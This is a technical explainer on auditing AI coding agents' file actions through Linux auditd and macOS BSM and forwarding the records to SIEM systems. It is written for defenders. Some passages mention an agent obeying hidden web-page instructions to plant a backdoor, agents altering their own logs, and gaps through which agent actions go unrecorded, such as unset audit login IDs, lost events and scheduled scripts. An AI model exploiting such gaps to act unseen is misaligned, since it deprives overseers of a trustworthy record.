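# Operating-system audit of AI agents' file activity on Linux, macOS and Windows, and its integration with SIEM systems

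## What an operating-system audit record is

In operating-system auditing, the operating system records security-relevant actions on a computer: who logged in, which program started, and which file a program opened, changed or deleted. Linux, macOS and Windows each have a built-in audit facility. An administrator sets audit rules that select which actions to record, and the operating system produces an audit event whenever a program takes one of those actions. Organisations with many machines usually send these events to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which stores and searches logs from all the machines and raises alerts.

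An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as file edits and shell commands, and ordinary software carries them out. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on developers' machines, which hold source code, configuration files and passwords. These agents can keep their own logs, but checking those logs against what happened to the files requires a separate record, which the operating system can provide.

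### Processes, system calls and files

The kernel is the core of the operating system. Only the kernel controls the disk, memory and network directly, so every other program has to go through it. A running program is called a process, and it has its own memory and identifying number. When a process needs something that only the kernel can do, it makes a system call, which the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* defines as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Programmers usually call a library function that makes the system call for them. Auditing system calls therefore works the same way whatever language a program is written in.

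To read a file, a process first opens it by passing the file's path to the kernel. The kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the open file in all later calls, as the Linux man-pages' *open(2)* explains. The Windows equivalent is a handle. Later read and write calls identify the file only by its descriptor or handle, so the open call is where an audit can link the path to the process and account. A record of that call shows that the process gained access to the file, but not how much it then read.

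Each process runs under an account, which determines what the process may do. Windows identifies accounts by a security identifier (SID) and gives each process a token, an object that holds the process's identity and privileges. Linux and macOS identify accounts by a numeric user ID.

A process normally has a parent, which is the process that started it. On Linux, a process creates a child by duplicating itself (fork), and the child then usually loads a different program (exec). Windows creates the child and loads its program in one step. The child normally inherits its parent's account. Anyone with a record of each process start can follow the chain of parents, called the process ancestry, from a program that opened a file back to the shell that launched it, and then to whatever launched the shell.

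### From a model's output to a system call

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a monitoring prototype for Linux, divides an agent into a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that passes text between them. The model often runs in a data centre far from the files. It returns text that names a tool and supplies arguments, for instance the shell tool and a command to search a folder. The control loop passes this request to the framework on the local machine. The framework starts a shell as a child process, the shell starts the search program, and the search program makes system calls to open each file. The output returns to the model as text, and the loop repeats.

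One sentence from a user can trigger many such calls. Zheng and colleagues give the example of telling an agent to find and fix a bug in an authentication module. The agent may open source files, start a compiler and then start Python to run the tests, and nobody can list those steps in advance. Some tools, such as a built-in editor, can bypass the shell and open and write the file from within the agent program's own process.

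A search program makes the same system calls whether a language model or a person starts it, so nothing in the calls shows which one did.

### Three layers of record

An agent's file activity can leave evidence in the agent-side log, the kernel's audit record and the SIEM. The agent-side log comes from the agent program or from hooks around its tool calls, and is the place to look for what the user and the model intended. According to Anthropic, Claude Code, for example, can export an event for each completed tool call, with the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and an identifier that ties the call to the user's prompt. An administrator or the developer has to configure the export, which by default redacts the prompt text and omits the shell command. Even with those details turned on, Claude Code truncates any single tool argument longer than 512 characters, so the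 event for a large file edit will not contain the whole edit.

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of security, goes further and recommends logging the model's reasoning as well as its inputs, outputs and tool calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the chain of delegated permissions and the outcome of each policy check. Claude Code's event for model responses, however, excludes the model's thinking text. An agent-side log can also record a tool call that the user rejected, which no kernel record will contain because the call never became a system call.

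The weakness of this layer, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, is that the process under audit writes the agent's transcript to files that the agent's own tools can modify. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents use a simple log file in JSON, a common text format, without the protection that operating systems give their logs, and that a malicious tool can overwrite it. Sending events to another machine as they occur reduces this problem, because later tampering cannot reach the copies already sent, but it does not capture actions that the agent never logged. Scripts that the agent generates, and child processes that take no part in its logging, can act on files without leaving an entry in the agent's trace, as Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent-Warden*, another Linux prototype.

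The kernel's audit record shows what was done. Red Hat's *Audit system architecture* explains that, on Linux, the kernel compares each system call with its filters and, where the audit rules call for it, passes the event to the audit daemon, a background program outside the kernel that writes the entry to a log file. The operating system's access control protects this file, for example through strict permissions on the log directory or an attribute that allows data to be added but not changed. This protection is most useful when the agent's account has no administrator rights.

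A kernel record doesn't show why an action was taken. Zheng and colleagues imagine an agent that is meant to tidy up code but reads a web page with hidden instructions and plants a backdoor instead. A monitor inside the application would show a successful script execution, and a monitor at system level would show a shell writing to a file. Neither would show that the agent was following the hidden instructions. File events are still useful without the prompt. If a process opened a file full of passwords, the security team wants to know whatever the prompt was, and the prompt helps mainly in deciding what to do next. For file auditing, the paper therefore goes too far in calling system-level events without the model's instructions "meaningless noise".

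A SIEM receives all its records from forwarders, the programs that send them off each machine, and makes them comparable. Wazuh's *Monitoring Linux system calls*, from the maker of an open-source SIEM, describes the usual sequence, in which the manager decodes incoming audit events, converts them to common field names and checks them against detection rules. Events recorded by the AI agent itself can go to the same SIEM. Anthropic says that Claude Code emits only the raw events and leaves correlation and alerting to the SIEM. With both kinds of record in one store, an analyst can investigate what happened across machines and in what order. The two kinds are hard to join because the identifier that Claude Code gives each prompt has no counterpart in a kernel record. The analyst has to match them on time, machine, account and process, of which an organisation can choose only the account beforehand.

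### Agent account or shared account

Many agents run under the account of the person who started them. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex has the permissions of a real user by default. Anthropic warns that once a developer approves a shell command in Claude Code, the command can write anywhere the developer's account can, unless operating-system sandboxing is on. Claude Code's agent-side log also attributes a session's commands and file edits to the developer who started it.

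Suppose a developer changes a configuration file by hand and her agent changes it again a minute later. Both audit events carry her account name. To tell them apart, the analyst has to look at the program's name and check whether each process descends from the agent program. This works as long as the descent is direct. If the agent writes a script that the system's scheduler runs overnight, the process that touches the file descends from the scheduler, not the agent. An audit rule on a shared account also records the developer's work along with the agent's, which adds volume and may lead the developer to object.

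Giving the agent its own account, which no person uses, removes most of this difficulty. One rule can select everything done under that account, and one search can retrieve it. Records of the overnight script also show the account name if the script runs under the same account. On Linux, the audit login ID also helps, because every process in a session inherits it, even after a change of user.

OpenAI adopted separate accounts so that Windows Firewall could apply a rule to the agent's commands alone. This was not possible in its first Windows sandbox, which ran commands as the real user with a restricted token. The redesign runs commands under two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. Easier auditing seems to be a by-product, and it is only partial because the main Codex program still runs as the real user. OpenAI also keeps the older design as a fallback, with a token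 derived from the current user. Going by these descriptions, one line in a configuration file determines whether a command's file activity appears under a Codex account or the developer's own.

Setting up the separate accounts requires administrator rights. The installer must also give these accounts read access to folders that Windows otherwise closes to other users, such as the developer's profile directory.

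Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview in which each agent gets its own account. One stated goal is that an agent's actions be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". In the December 2025 version of that page, the feature was off by default and only an administrator could enable it. In a November 2025 blog post, Microsoft (2025) promised that administrators would be able to follow agents under these accounts with the event-log tools they already know.

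An account name still identifies only the agent, not the task, session or prompt. If two agents share an account, the name doesn't distinguish them, just as it doesn't distinguish a developer from an agent running under her account.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company runs an AI agent on a server, web-03, under the account agent-deploy, which no person uses. An engineer asks the agent to find out why the company's online shop cannot reach its database. Within two minutes, the agent acts on two files in the folder /srv/shop. It runs a shell command that prints credentials.env, which contains the database password. Its editing tool rewrites config.yaml with a new database address. The agent then starts a deployment script that changes the permissions of config.yaml so that every account on the server can read and modify it.

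An honest repair could take exactly these steps, and so could an agent that had followed instructions hidden in a web page. With detailed logging on in the agent, and audit rules covering the folder, the records might look like this:

| Action | Agent-side log | Kernel's audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Reads credentials.env | Shell tool, text of the command, link to the engineer's prompt | agent-deploy; a file-printing program opened the file for reading; success |
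| Rewrites config.yaml | Editing tool, with long arguments cut short | agent-deploy; the agent program opened the file for writing; success |
| Changes permissions of config.yaml | Shell tool, start of the deployment script; no mention of permissions | agent-deploy; a permission-changing program set new permissions; success |

Someone who reads only the agent's log is most likely to miss the permission change. The kernel's record shows that the agent program opened config.yaml for writing, but not which lines changed, so the team would need a backup or a version history to see the old database address. In the SIEM, an analyst could compare both sets of records with the database server's logs and look for a login with the same password from an unfamiliar machine.

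### Documentation, benchmarks, prototypes and field reports

Manuals and vendors' design pages are the best source for what an audit facility should record and how to configure it, but they only describe the design. For instance, Microsoft's statement that agent actions should be distinguishable is a goal, not a test result.

Benchmarks measure how much auditing slows a machine down and how many events are lost, meaning that an action matched a rule but its record never reached storage. *Auditable Agents* (2026) includes the handling of missing logs among the questions to ask about any agent system, and answering it for kernel records requires measurement under load. The results apply to the hardware, rules and workload tested, and an agent that compiles a large project will produce far more events than one that edits a letter.

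Research prototypes show that file events can be linked to the model output behind them in cases the researchers chose. Zheng and colleagues tried to make this link, and *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attempts it for delayed actions like the overnight script. Zheng and colleagues measured their tool's overhead on one server with one agent and three tasks, which is weak evidence of its overhead at a company with thousands of machines.

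Only field reports describe how auditing works in practice. They come from organisations that use agents for real work and compare the agents' own logs with kernel records from the same machines. These reports can reveal gaps that no manual mentions, but each depends on how one organisation configured its systems, and outsiders can seldom check the underlying logs.

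## Linux: what the audit subsystem records

Once an administrator has enabled auditing, Linux records logins and some other security events without any rules, because regulations require them. The manual page for rule files, *audit.rules(7)*, describes these events as hard-wired (Grubb, 2023). Linux records file access only after someone loads a rule that covers it. The kernel's record of an agent's file activity therefore depends on the rules in force when the agent acted.

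### From system call to log file

In the invented example, the agent on web-03 runs cat in a shell to print /srv/shop/credentials.env. The cat program opens the file with the openat system call. When the call starts, the kernel saves its number and first four arguments. It adds the file's path name and details as it looks the file up. It compares the call with the audit rules only after the call has finished and the result is known, so a rule can select only opens that failed, or only those that failed with a particular error.

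The kernel first checks the system call against a mask of the calls that the rules cover. A user of the Linux-audit mailing list traced this step through the source code of Linux 6.1. If the mask does not include the call, the kernel skips the rules. Otherwise it goes through them in order and stops at the first match.

If the matching rule requires an event, the kernel queues the event's records in memory. The audit daemon, auditd, reads the queue and appends the records to a log file. The path is /var/log/audit/audit.log in the auditd guide from SIEM vendor Elastic. Plugins can send copies to other machines.

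Every rule belongs to one of six filter lists:

- The exit list holds nearly all rules about files and system calls. The kernel consults it when a call finishes.
- The task list applies only at the moment when one process creates another. Administrators rarely use it.
- The user list removes some of the messages that programs, rather than the kernel, send to the audit system.
- The exclude list drops whole types of record, or everything from a given account or program.
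- The filesystem list normally serves to ignore an entire special-purpose file system, such as the one that kernel developers use for debugging.
- The io_uring list covers file operations that programs submit through io_uring, an interface for queueing many operations at once, so an administrator who wants records of those operations needs rules there as well.

Elastic's guide also mentions an entry list, which the kernel checked at the start of a system call. Current kernels no longer have this list, and auditctl, the program that loads rules, moves any rule written for it to the exit list.

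According to the auditctl manual that Ubuntu publishes, the audit package on many systems installs the default rule `-a never,task`, which exempts each new process from all audit rules to save a little processor time. While this rule is in place, any file rules an administrator adds will load but never match. The manual's remedy is to delete the file `10-no-audit.rules` from the rules directory and add `10-base-config.rules`. An agent that was already running then needs a restart, because the exemption attaches to a process when it starts.

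### Control, file and system-call rules

Rules normally live in a text file, /etc/audit/audit.rules, and come in three kinds. Control rules configure the audit system itself. Elastic gives these as the usual defaults:

```
-D
-b 8192
-f 1
--backlog_wait_time 60000
```

The first line deletes any rules already loaded. The other three control the queue and what happens when it is full. Another control rule, `-e 2`, usually goes at the end of the file and locks the configuration until the machine restarts. The kernel then rejects and logs any attempt to change the rules. This lock is useful on a machine where an agent can obtain administrator rights.

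A file rule selects access to a file or folder. For web-03, it could look like this:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/srv/shop -F perm=rwa -F uid=agent-deploy -F key=agent-shop
```

The opening part adds the rule to the end of the exit list and makes the kernel create an event whenever the rule matches. Each `-F` adds a field. All the fields except the key are conditions, and a call must meet all of them. `arch=b64` restricts the rule to 64-bit system calls. `dir` covers the folder and everything beneath it, whereas `path` would cover a single file. `perm=rwa` selects reads, writes and attribute changes, and `uid` selects the agent's account. The key is a label of up to 31 bytes that the kernel copies into each event so that an analyst can search for it.

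The `dir` condition stops at mount points. If the company keeps the shop's images on a separate disk mounted inside /srv/shop, the rule does not cover them unless the administrator adds a `-q` rule that makes the mounted folder equivalent to the watched one. Wildcards do not work in paths, so a rule cannot match every file that ends in .env.

Many guides, Elastic's among them, use an older syntax called a watch:

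```
-w /srv/shop -p rwa -k agent-shop
```

For an existing folder, this watch does almost the same as the current form without its `uid` condition. The manuals now deprecate the old form, mainly because it slows the machine. A watch has no `arch` field, so the kernel has to consider every system call. The other reason, according to a July 2026 reply on the Linux-audit mailing list, is that the current form gives exact control over what the rule covers. A 2023 reply on the same list explains that the old form behaves differently depending on whether the path exists and whether it ends in a slash.

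Another reason to avoid watches for agents is that a watch accepts only a permission class and a key, so it cannot filter for the agent's account.

Converting old rules needs some care. The July 2026 exchange began when a user's auditd 4.0.2 failed to load its rules if a path did not exist yet. The reply suggested trying a newer version. Agents often create folders as they work, so an administrator should run `auditctl -l`, which lists the loaded rules, to check that a rule for a future folder is there. In the Linux-audit mailing list's *Replacing file watch (-w) with syscall*, a user worried that his new rule would examine every system call, because it was listed with `-S all`. The reply explained that the permission filter selects the calls internally and the listing doesn't display them. Grubb's message on converting a watch on the password file `/etc/shadow` includes a more informative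 listing, with open, truncate, rename, mkdir and link among the calls.

System-call rules name the calls directly. Three of them would add useful evidence on web-03:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F uid=agent-deploy -F key=agent-exec
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S open,openat,openat2 -F exit=-EACCES -F uid=agent-deploy -F key=agent-denied
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S open,openat,openat2 -F exit=-EPERM -F uid=agent-deploy -F key=agent-denied
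```

The first rule records every program that the agent's account starts, anywhere on the machine. The other two record files that the account tried to open but lacked permission for, with one rule for each of the two error codes Linux uses for a permission problem. An agent that keeps trying to open files outside its task would appear in these records even if it never read one.

The kernel evaluates system-call rules for every system call that any program makes, not just the agent's. The auditctl manual therefore advises administrators to merge rules that differ only in the system calls they list, and to use file rules where they can.

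All four rules cover 64-bit calls only. A machine that also runs 32-bit programs needs a second copy of each rule with `arch=b32`, because 32-bit and 64-bit programs use different call numbers. For machines where 32-bit programs are not expected, Grubb suggests a single rule that records any 32-bit call in place of these copies.

The order of the rules also matters, because the kernel stops at the first match. If cat fails to open a file in /srv/shop for lack of permission, the event matches both agent-shop and agent-denied but carries only the key of the rule that comes first, so a search for the other key will miss it. Rules that suppress events have to come before the rules they limit. To avoid a record each time the agent reads one of the shop's thousands of library files, an administrator would put a `never` rule for the subfolder that holds them at the top.

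When the agent shares a developer's account, selecting by program instead of account captures only part of its activity. The `exe` field matches a process only while it is running the specified program, so a rule for the agent program would record what its built-in editor does but miss cat, chmod and everything else that it starts as a separate process. The `ppid` field, which selects by parent process, matches only direct children.

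The manual also describes comparisons between fields. One of its examples finds administrators who open other people's files, by comparing the account that logged in with the file's owner. The same method works for an agent:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/home -F perm=rwa -F uid=agent-deploy -C uid!=obj_uid -F key=agent-others
```

This records the agent's access to anything under /home that its own account does not own.

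### Read, write, execute and attribute change

The letters r, w, x and a in a file rule stand for groups of system calls, not file permissions. The audit system leaves out the read and write calls themselves because, according to the auditctl manual, they "would overwhelm the logs". A program may make thousands of these calls after opening a file. To detect reading and writing, the audit system instead checks the flags on the open call, which indicate the access the program requests.

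The Linux kernel *audit* patch that introduced these classes uses a file open's flags to classify it as a read, a write or both. Opening a file read-only counts as a read, opening it write-only counts as a write, and opening it read-write counts as both. If the program also asks the kernel to create the file if it is missing, or to empty it first, the open counts as a write whatever the other flags are.

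The event for credentials.env therefore doesn't show how much of the file cat read, or how often. An agent program that opens a file in the morning and rereads it all day through the same descriptor produces one event. A write event also doesn't show whether the file changed, since a program can open a file for writing and close it without changing anything.

The read class also includes calls other than open. The Linux kernel's *audit_read.h* lists calls that read the target of a symbolic link, calls that read a file's extended attributes (extra labels stored with the file) and the call that manages disk quotas. The write class includes calls that create, rename and delete files, so a rule with `perm=w` records deletions. The execute class covers running a file as a program.

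The attribute class has the least obvious contents. In version 6.19 of the Linux kernel, it consists of these calls:

| What changes | System calls |
|---|---|
| Permissions | chmod, fchmod, fchmodat |
| Owner or group | chown, lchown, fchown, fchownat, and 32-bit variants of the first three |
| Extended attributes, when set | setxattr, lsetxattr, fsetxattr, setxattrat |
| Extended attributes, when removed | removexattr, lremovexattr, fremovexattr, removexattrat |
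| Number of names the file has | link, linkat |

The last row is included because creating a hard link, a second name for the same file, changes the file system's count of that file's names. Developers maintain these lists by hand, so a new system call can be missing from its class until somebody adds it. Bencteux's kernel patch *audit* proposed one such addition in November 2025. Debian's *audit_change_attr.h*, from a 6.19.6 package, is slightly longer than the list above. The coverage of `perm=a` therefore depends on the kernel version. An administrator can test it by changing a file's attributes with the tools that the agent uses and looking for the event.

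### Reading the event for credentials.env

When cat opens the password file, the agent-shop rule matches and the kernel produces one event made up of several records. An invented but typical one, with some fields left out, would look like this in the log file:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791368521.408:5127): arch=c000003e syscall=257 success=yes exit=3 a0=ffffff9c a1=7ffd3c1e97b2 a2=0 a3=0 items=1 ppid=4180 pid=4181 auid=4294967295 uid=991 gid=991 euid=991 tty=(none) ses=4294967295 comm="cat" exe="/usr/bin/cat" key="agent-shop"
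type=CWD msg=audit(1791368521.408:5127): cwd="/srv/shop"
type=PATH msg=audit(1791368521.408:5127): item=0 name="credentials.env" inode=393301 dev=08:01 mode=0100640 ouid=0 ogid=991 nametype=NORMAL
type=PROCTITLE msg=audit(1791368521.408:5127): proctitle=6361740063726564656E7469616C732E656E76
```

The bracket after `audit` holds the time, in seconds since the start of 1970, and then a serial number, 5127. All four records share both values, so a program reading the log can group them. Other events can have more records, such as the single rename in Elastic's guide, which produces eight kernel messages.

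The SYSCALL record describes the call and the process that made it. `arch=c000003e` and `syscall=257` mean openat on a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor. The call succeeded, and `exit=3` is the file descriptor that the kernel returned. The fields `a0` to `a3` hold the first four arguments in hexadecimal. Here `a0` is a special value that makes the kernel start from the process's current folder, and `a2` holds the flags, where zero means read only. `a1` is only the memory address where cat stored the path name, so a rule cannot use the argument fields to match a path.

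`pid` is the number of the cat process, and `ppid` is the number of its parent, the shell. To identify process 4180, the analyst looks for its start event, which the agent-exec rule recorded along with the shell's own parent. She repeats this step until she reaches the agent program. The kernel reuses process numbers, so she needs the latest start event before the event in question.

`uid=991` is the agent-deploy account. `auid` is the audit login ID and `ses` is the login session number, and both hold a value that means "not set". `comm` is a short name that a process can change, so `exe`, the full path of the program file, is better evidence of what was running. The key shows which rule matched.

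The CWD record gives the process's current folder, and the PATH record gives the file name as cat passed it to the kernel. Joined, they form the full path, `/srv/shop/credentials.env`. The PATH record also contains the file's inode number (which identifies it within the file system), device, permissions and owner. The PROCTITLE record holds the command line in hexadecimal, which here decodes to `cat credentials.env`. Analysts usually decode these records with the search program `ausearch -i`, which turns the numbers into names, rather than by hand.

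The agent's other two actions produce events of the same form. For the rewrite of config.yaml, `exe` would name the agent program, because the editing tool runs inside it, and `a2` would hold the flags for writing. Some editors write a temporary file and then rename it over the old one, in which case the log contains an open of the temporary file followed by a rename. For the permission change, `exe` would be /usr/bin/chmod and `a2` would hold the new permissions, 1b6 in hexadecimal, which is 666 in octal. The PATH record holds the permissions that the kernel found when it looked up the file, before the change, so the analyst can see both the old and new settings.

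To see at a glance which files the agent touched in a week, she can combine two commands from Grubb's manual page:

```
ausearch --start this-week -k agent-shop --raw | aureport --file --summary
```

### When the path name is incomplete or missing

Joining the CWD and PATH records does not always give the right path, because a program can also name a file relative to another folder it has open. Briggs (2018), in *fs*, part of a discussion of a proposed kernel change, quotes a test by the developer Ondrej Mosnacek in which this happens. The PATH record gives the name as "b" and the CWD record gives /root/Dokumenty/Kernel, but `a0` is 5, so the name is relative to the folder the process has open as descriptor 5. An analyst who joined the two records would get the path of a file that may not exist. The proposed change would add that folder's path to the event.

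This matters for agents because they search folders so often. GNU grep, the usual Linux search program, opens files this way when it searches a folder and its subfolders. The agent-shop rule still matches those opens because the kernel checks the file's location, not the name the program used. But the records may contain only bare file names, and a project can have forty files called config.yaml. The inode and device numbers identify which one was opened if the file still exists or somebody kept a list matching those numbers to paths.

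Even a full path does not reliably identify a file. In a 2011 discussion on the Linux-audit mailing list, one participant described an extreme case in which 4,000 processes open the same file under 4,000 different names, somebody deletes all the names, and the processes then change the file's permissions through their open descriptors. By then the file has no path. The participant concluded that the log could identify it only by inode and device together, and that the device number was not dependable.

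Failed calls raise a separate problem. In October 2025, Al Viro, who maintains the kernel's file-system layer, noticed that one of his own patches would change which failed calls have a path name in the log. He asked on the Linux-audit mailing list whether that mattered, and listed what the kernel does for openat2, a newer version of openat:

1. It checks the size of the structure in which the program passes its options.
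2. It copies that structure from the program's memory.
3. It checks the options.
4. It copies the path name from the program's memory.
5. It reserves a file descriptor.
6. It allocates a structure for the open file.
7. It finds the file and opens it.

If the call fails in the first three steps, the record has no path name because the kernel has not read it yet. If it fails at step 4, the kernel tried to get a usable name and couldn't. From step 5 onwards, the record includes the name. Viro's patch made the kernel reserve a descriptor before copying the name, so a call from a process that already had too many files open would fail without leaving a path in the log.

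He saw three possible policies. Developers could preserve the present order in every call forever, but he thought this would please only audit users, and he suspected that earlier changes had already broken the order unnoticed. They could treat the order as free to change, which he preferred. Or they could copy path names as early as possible in every call, which would give audit users a clear rule but require many edits. He pointed out that no document specified the order, so audit users could rely only on current behaviour.

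When opening a file, the kernel has so far continued to copy the name before reserving the descriptor. *do_sys_openat2(): get rid of useless check, switch to CLASS(filename)* (Viro, 2026), a later version of the patch, keeps that order. The patch is part of a large revision of how the kernel handles file names, outlined in *struct filename series* (Viro, 2026). The revision reached the main kernel in *Pull vfs 'struct filename' updates from Al Viro* (Torvalds).

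This has little practical effect on agent audits. Security teams are most interested in refusals, where the agent tried to open a file that its account may not read. These happen at step 7, well after the kernel has obtained the file's name. In an example from Elastic's guide, an ordinary user tries and fails to print /etc/sudoers, and the event contains the full path. Analysts should still expect a few failed calls with no PATH record, and should not treat the missing record as suspicious.

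### The audit login ID and agents that run as services

The audit login ID (`auid`) was not set in the event for credentials.env because of how Linux assigns it. When a person logs in, the login software runs a module, pam_loginuid, that writes the user's ID into the first process of the session. Later processes inherit it, so switching users with su or sudo changes `uid` but not `auid`. Only a process with the CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL privilege can change `auid` afterwards. The control rule `--loginuid-immutable` prevents even that, though according to the auditctl manual it causes problems in certain kinds of containers.

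On most distributions, systemd starts system services at boot without a login, so nothing sets an audit login ID for them. The kernel stores an unset ID as -1, which the log shows as 4294967295 because user IDs are unsigned integers. The ID stays unset even when an engineer logs in and restarts the agent's service, because systemd rather than her shell starts the new process.

Compliance rules are usually about people. To leave out background services, they commonly contain a pair of conditions that Grubb's manual page also recommends for selecting the real users of a system. A rule on permission changes might read:

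```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S chmod,fchmod,fchmodat -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -F key=perm_mod
```

The first condition selects people's accounts, which most distributions number from 1000 upwards. The second is needed because 4294967295 is also greater than 1000. When the agent on web-03 makes config.yaml writable for every account, its `auid` meets the first condition but not the second, so this rule produces no event. A company could pass its compliance audit with such rules and have no kernel record of anything the agent did to the company's files.

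Removing the second condition would bring the agent in, together with every other service on the server. A rule on `uid` is more precise:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S chmod,fchmod,fchmodat -F uid=agent-deploy -F key=agent-perm
```

Which rules match depends on how the agent was started. In this table, agent-deploy has the number 991 and the engineer has the number 1004:

| How the agent starts | auid | uid | Compliance rule matches | Rule on uid matches |
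|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a system service under agent-deploy | unset | 991 | No | Yes |
| From a direct login to agent-deploy | 991 | 991 | No | Yes |
| By the engineer, using sudo to switch to agent-deploy | 1004 | 991 | Yes | Yes |
| By the engineer, under her own account | 1004 | 1004 | Yes | No |

The third arrangement gives the most information because each event records both the agent's account and the person who launched it. In the fourth, neither field distinguishes the agent from the engineer. The session number helps only if the agent has its own login session, and an agent that the engineer starts in her own terminal shares hers.

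A rule on `uid` misses any command that the agent runs as root through sudo, because that command's `uid` is 0. If the agent runs as a service, `auid` is unset, so nothing in the event identifies the agent directly and the analyst has to trace the parent processes. For a few sensitive files, such as credentials.env, the administrator can omit the account condition and record everyone's access. She can also give the service its own audit login ID. The PAMName setting in systemd opens a login-style session for a service, and if that session runs pam_loginuid, the agent's processes keep agent-deploy's user ID in `auid` even after they switch to root. A rule on `auid=agent-deploy` then selects all of them.

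### Full queues and lost events

The only buffer between the kernel and auditd is a queue of limited size. The kernel's default limit is 64 records, which the default rule file in Elastic's guide raises to 8,192. If an agent searches a folder of 20,000 files and a rule covers every open, the kernel produces 80,000 records within seconds, at four records per event. The queue fills up unless auditd writes them to disk as fast as they arrive.

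When the queue is full, the kernel makes the process that caused the event wait for space, for up to 60 seconds by default. This slows the agent's search but keeps the log complete. `auditctl -s`, which prints the state of the audit system, shows how much time processes have spent waiting. If the queue is still full after the wait, the kernel discards the record, adds one to a counter called `lost`, and takes the action set by the failure mode.

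The kernel has three failure modes. In mode 0 it does nothing further. In mode 1, the default, it prints a message to its own log. In mode 2 it panics, halting the whole machine so that nothing can happen unrecorded. The same setting applies when the kernel runs out of memory, cannot deliver records to auditd, or exceeds any rate limit the administrator has set. The auditctl manual suggests that mode 2 is probably the right choice for secure environments. On a server that runs an agent, it seems a poor choice unless the rules are narrow, because an ordinary search of a large folder could take the company's shop offline. Mode 1 with a larger queue and an alert on the counter is more practical.

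An administrator can check a particular run by setting the counter to zero with `auditctl --reset-lost` before the agent starts and reading it when the agent has finished. If it is still zero, no record was lost in the queue during the run. If it has risen to 300, the log is missing 300 records, which could concern any file or program because the counter covers the whole machine. The absence of an event for credentials.env would then not show that the agent never accessed the file. The counter does not include records that auditd could not write because the disk was full, or that a forwarder failed to send. The same status report also shows auditd's process ID, which is zero if the daemon is not running.

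## macOS: BSM auditing and its replacement, Endpoint Security

macOS has two facilities that can link a file access to the process responsible. The older one, BSM auditing, is part of the system and writes its own log, but Apple has switched it off by default and plans to remove it. Its replacement, Endpoint Security, passes events to separate programs, most of them from other companies, and those programs decide what to keep.

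### Selecting events by class

BSM stands for Basic Security Module. Sun Microsystems defined its record format and interface for the Solaris operating system. According to Apple's *AUDIT(4)*, McAfee Research wrote the open-source implementation, OpenBSM, under a contract with Apple in 2004.

As on Linux, the kernel produces a record when a process makes a system call that the settings select. A Linux rule can name a folder, whereas BSM settings name classes of event. The file `/etc/security/audit_event` gives each auditable action a number, a name and at least one class. Apple's *AUDIT_EVENT(5)* (2004) includes this sample entry:

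```
3:AUE_OPEN:open(2):fa
```

It assigns event number 3, an open call, to the class `fa`. The full file has further numbers for opening a file to read it, to write it and so on, and the kernel picks one from the flags on the call. Each class is one bit in a mask, as Apple's *AUDIT_CLASS(5)* (2004) explains, so the kernel can quickly check whether an event belongs to a selected class. These classes concern files:

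| Class | Meaning | Example from an agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| fr | File read | Opens credentials.env to read it |
| fw | File write | Opens config.yaml to write to it |
| fa | File attribute access | Checks a file's size or permissions |
| fm | File attribute modify | Changes the permissions of config.yaml |
| fc | File create | Makes a new file |
| fd | File delete | Deletes a file |
| cl | File close | Closes config.yaml after writing to it |

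The administrator lists the classes to record for everyone in the `flags` line of `/etc/security/audit_control`. A second file, `audit_user`, adds or removes classes for one account. This entry would record the agent account's file activity (apart from attribute checks and closes) and the programs it starts:

```
agent-deploy:fr,fw,fm,fc,fd,pc,ex:no
```

Login software attaches the resulting selection to the session, and every later process in the session inherits it. Background services have no login, so the kernel applies the `naflags` line of `audit_control` to them instead. An agent that runs as a service leaves file records only if `naflags` includes the file classes, and that setting also applies to every other background service on the Mac.

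The administrator cannot specify a path in these settings, so to record the agent's access to one password file, they also have to record every library and settings file that the agent's programs open. The analyst then filters the records with `auditreduce`.

A plus sign in front of a class limits it to successful actions, and a minus sign limits it to failed ones. Some compliance settings use the minus sign and so leave out most of what an agent does. Tenable's *APPL-26-001020* reproduces a US defence rule for macOS 26. The rule's title requires the audit of "all deletions of object attributes", but its text is about attempts that the system blocked. For the equivalent rule in macOS 12, the command in Tenable's *Monterey* adds `-fd`, which selects only failed deletions. If an agent deletes a file that its account is allowed to delete, this setting produces no record.

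### The event for credentials.env as tokens

Suppose that the agent from the invented example works on a Mac, where the shop's files are in /Users/Shared/shop. An engineer has logged in as agent-deploy and started the agent, which again runs cat to print the password file. The audit daemon, auditd, stores the event in a binary file called a trail. The program `praudit` would print it roughly like this:

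```
header,197,11,open(2) - read,0,Wed Oct  7 10:22:01 2026, + 408 msec
argument,2,0x0,flags
path,/Users/Shared/shop/credentials.env
attribute,100640,root,deploy,16777234,4719023,0
subject,agent-deploy,agent-deploy,deploy,agent-deploy,deploy,4181,100012,0,0.0.0.0
return,success,3
identity,1,com.apple.cat,complete,,complete,0x3f9a...
trailer,197
```

Each line is a token, a block of data with a fixed layout. Apple's *AUDIT.LOG(5)* lists the fields of each type:

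| Token | Contents in this record |
|---|---|
| header | Length of the record (197 bytes), format version, event, event sub-type and time |
| argument | Second argument of the open call, the flags; zero means read only |
| path | Name of the file |
| attribute | The file's permissions, owner, group, file system, inode number and device |
| subject | Audit user ID, effective user and group, real user and group, process number, session number, terminal port and terminal address |
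| return | Result of the call and the file descriptor it returned |
| identity | Code-signing details of the program: type of signer, identifier, developer's team (empty here) and a hash |
| trailer | The length again, so that a reader can check that the record is complete |

The first user ID in the subject token is the audit user ID, which corresponds to the audit login ID on Linux and also stays the same after an account switch.

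The identity token has no counterpart in the Linux event. It contains a hash of the signed program, so a different program renamed "cat" would have a different hash. For a script, the token would identify the interpreter, such as Python, and not the script itself.

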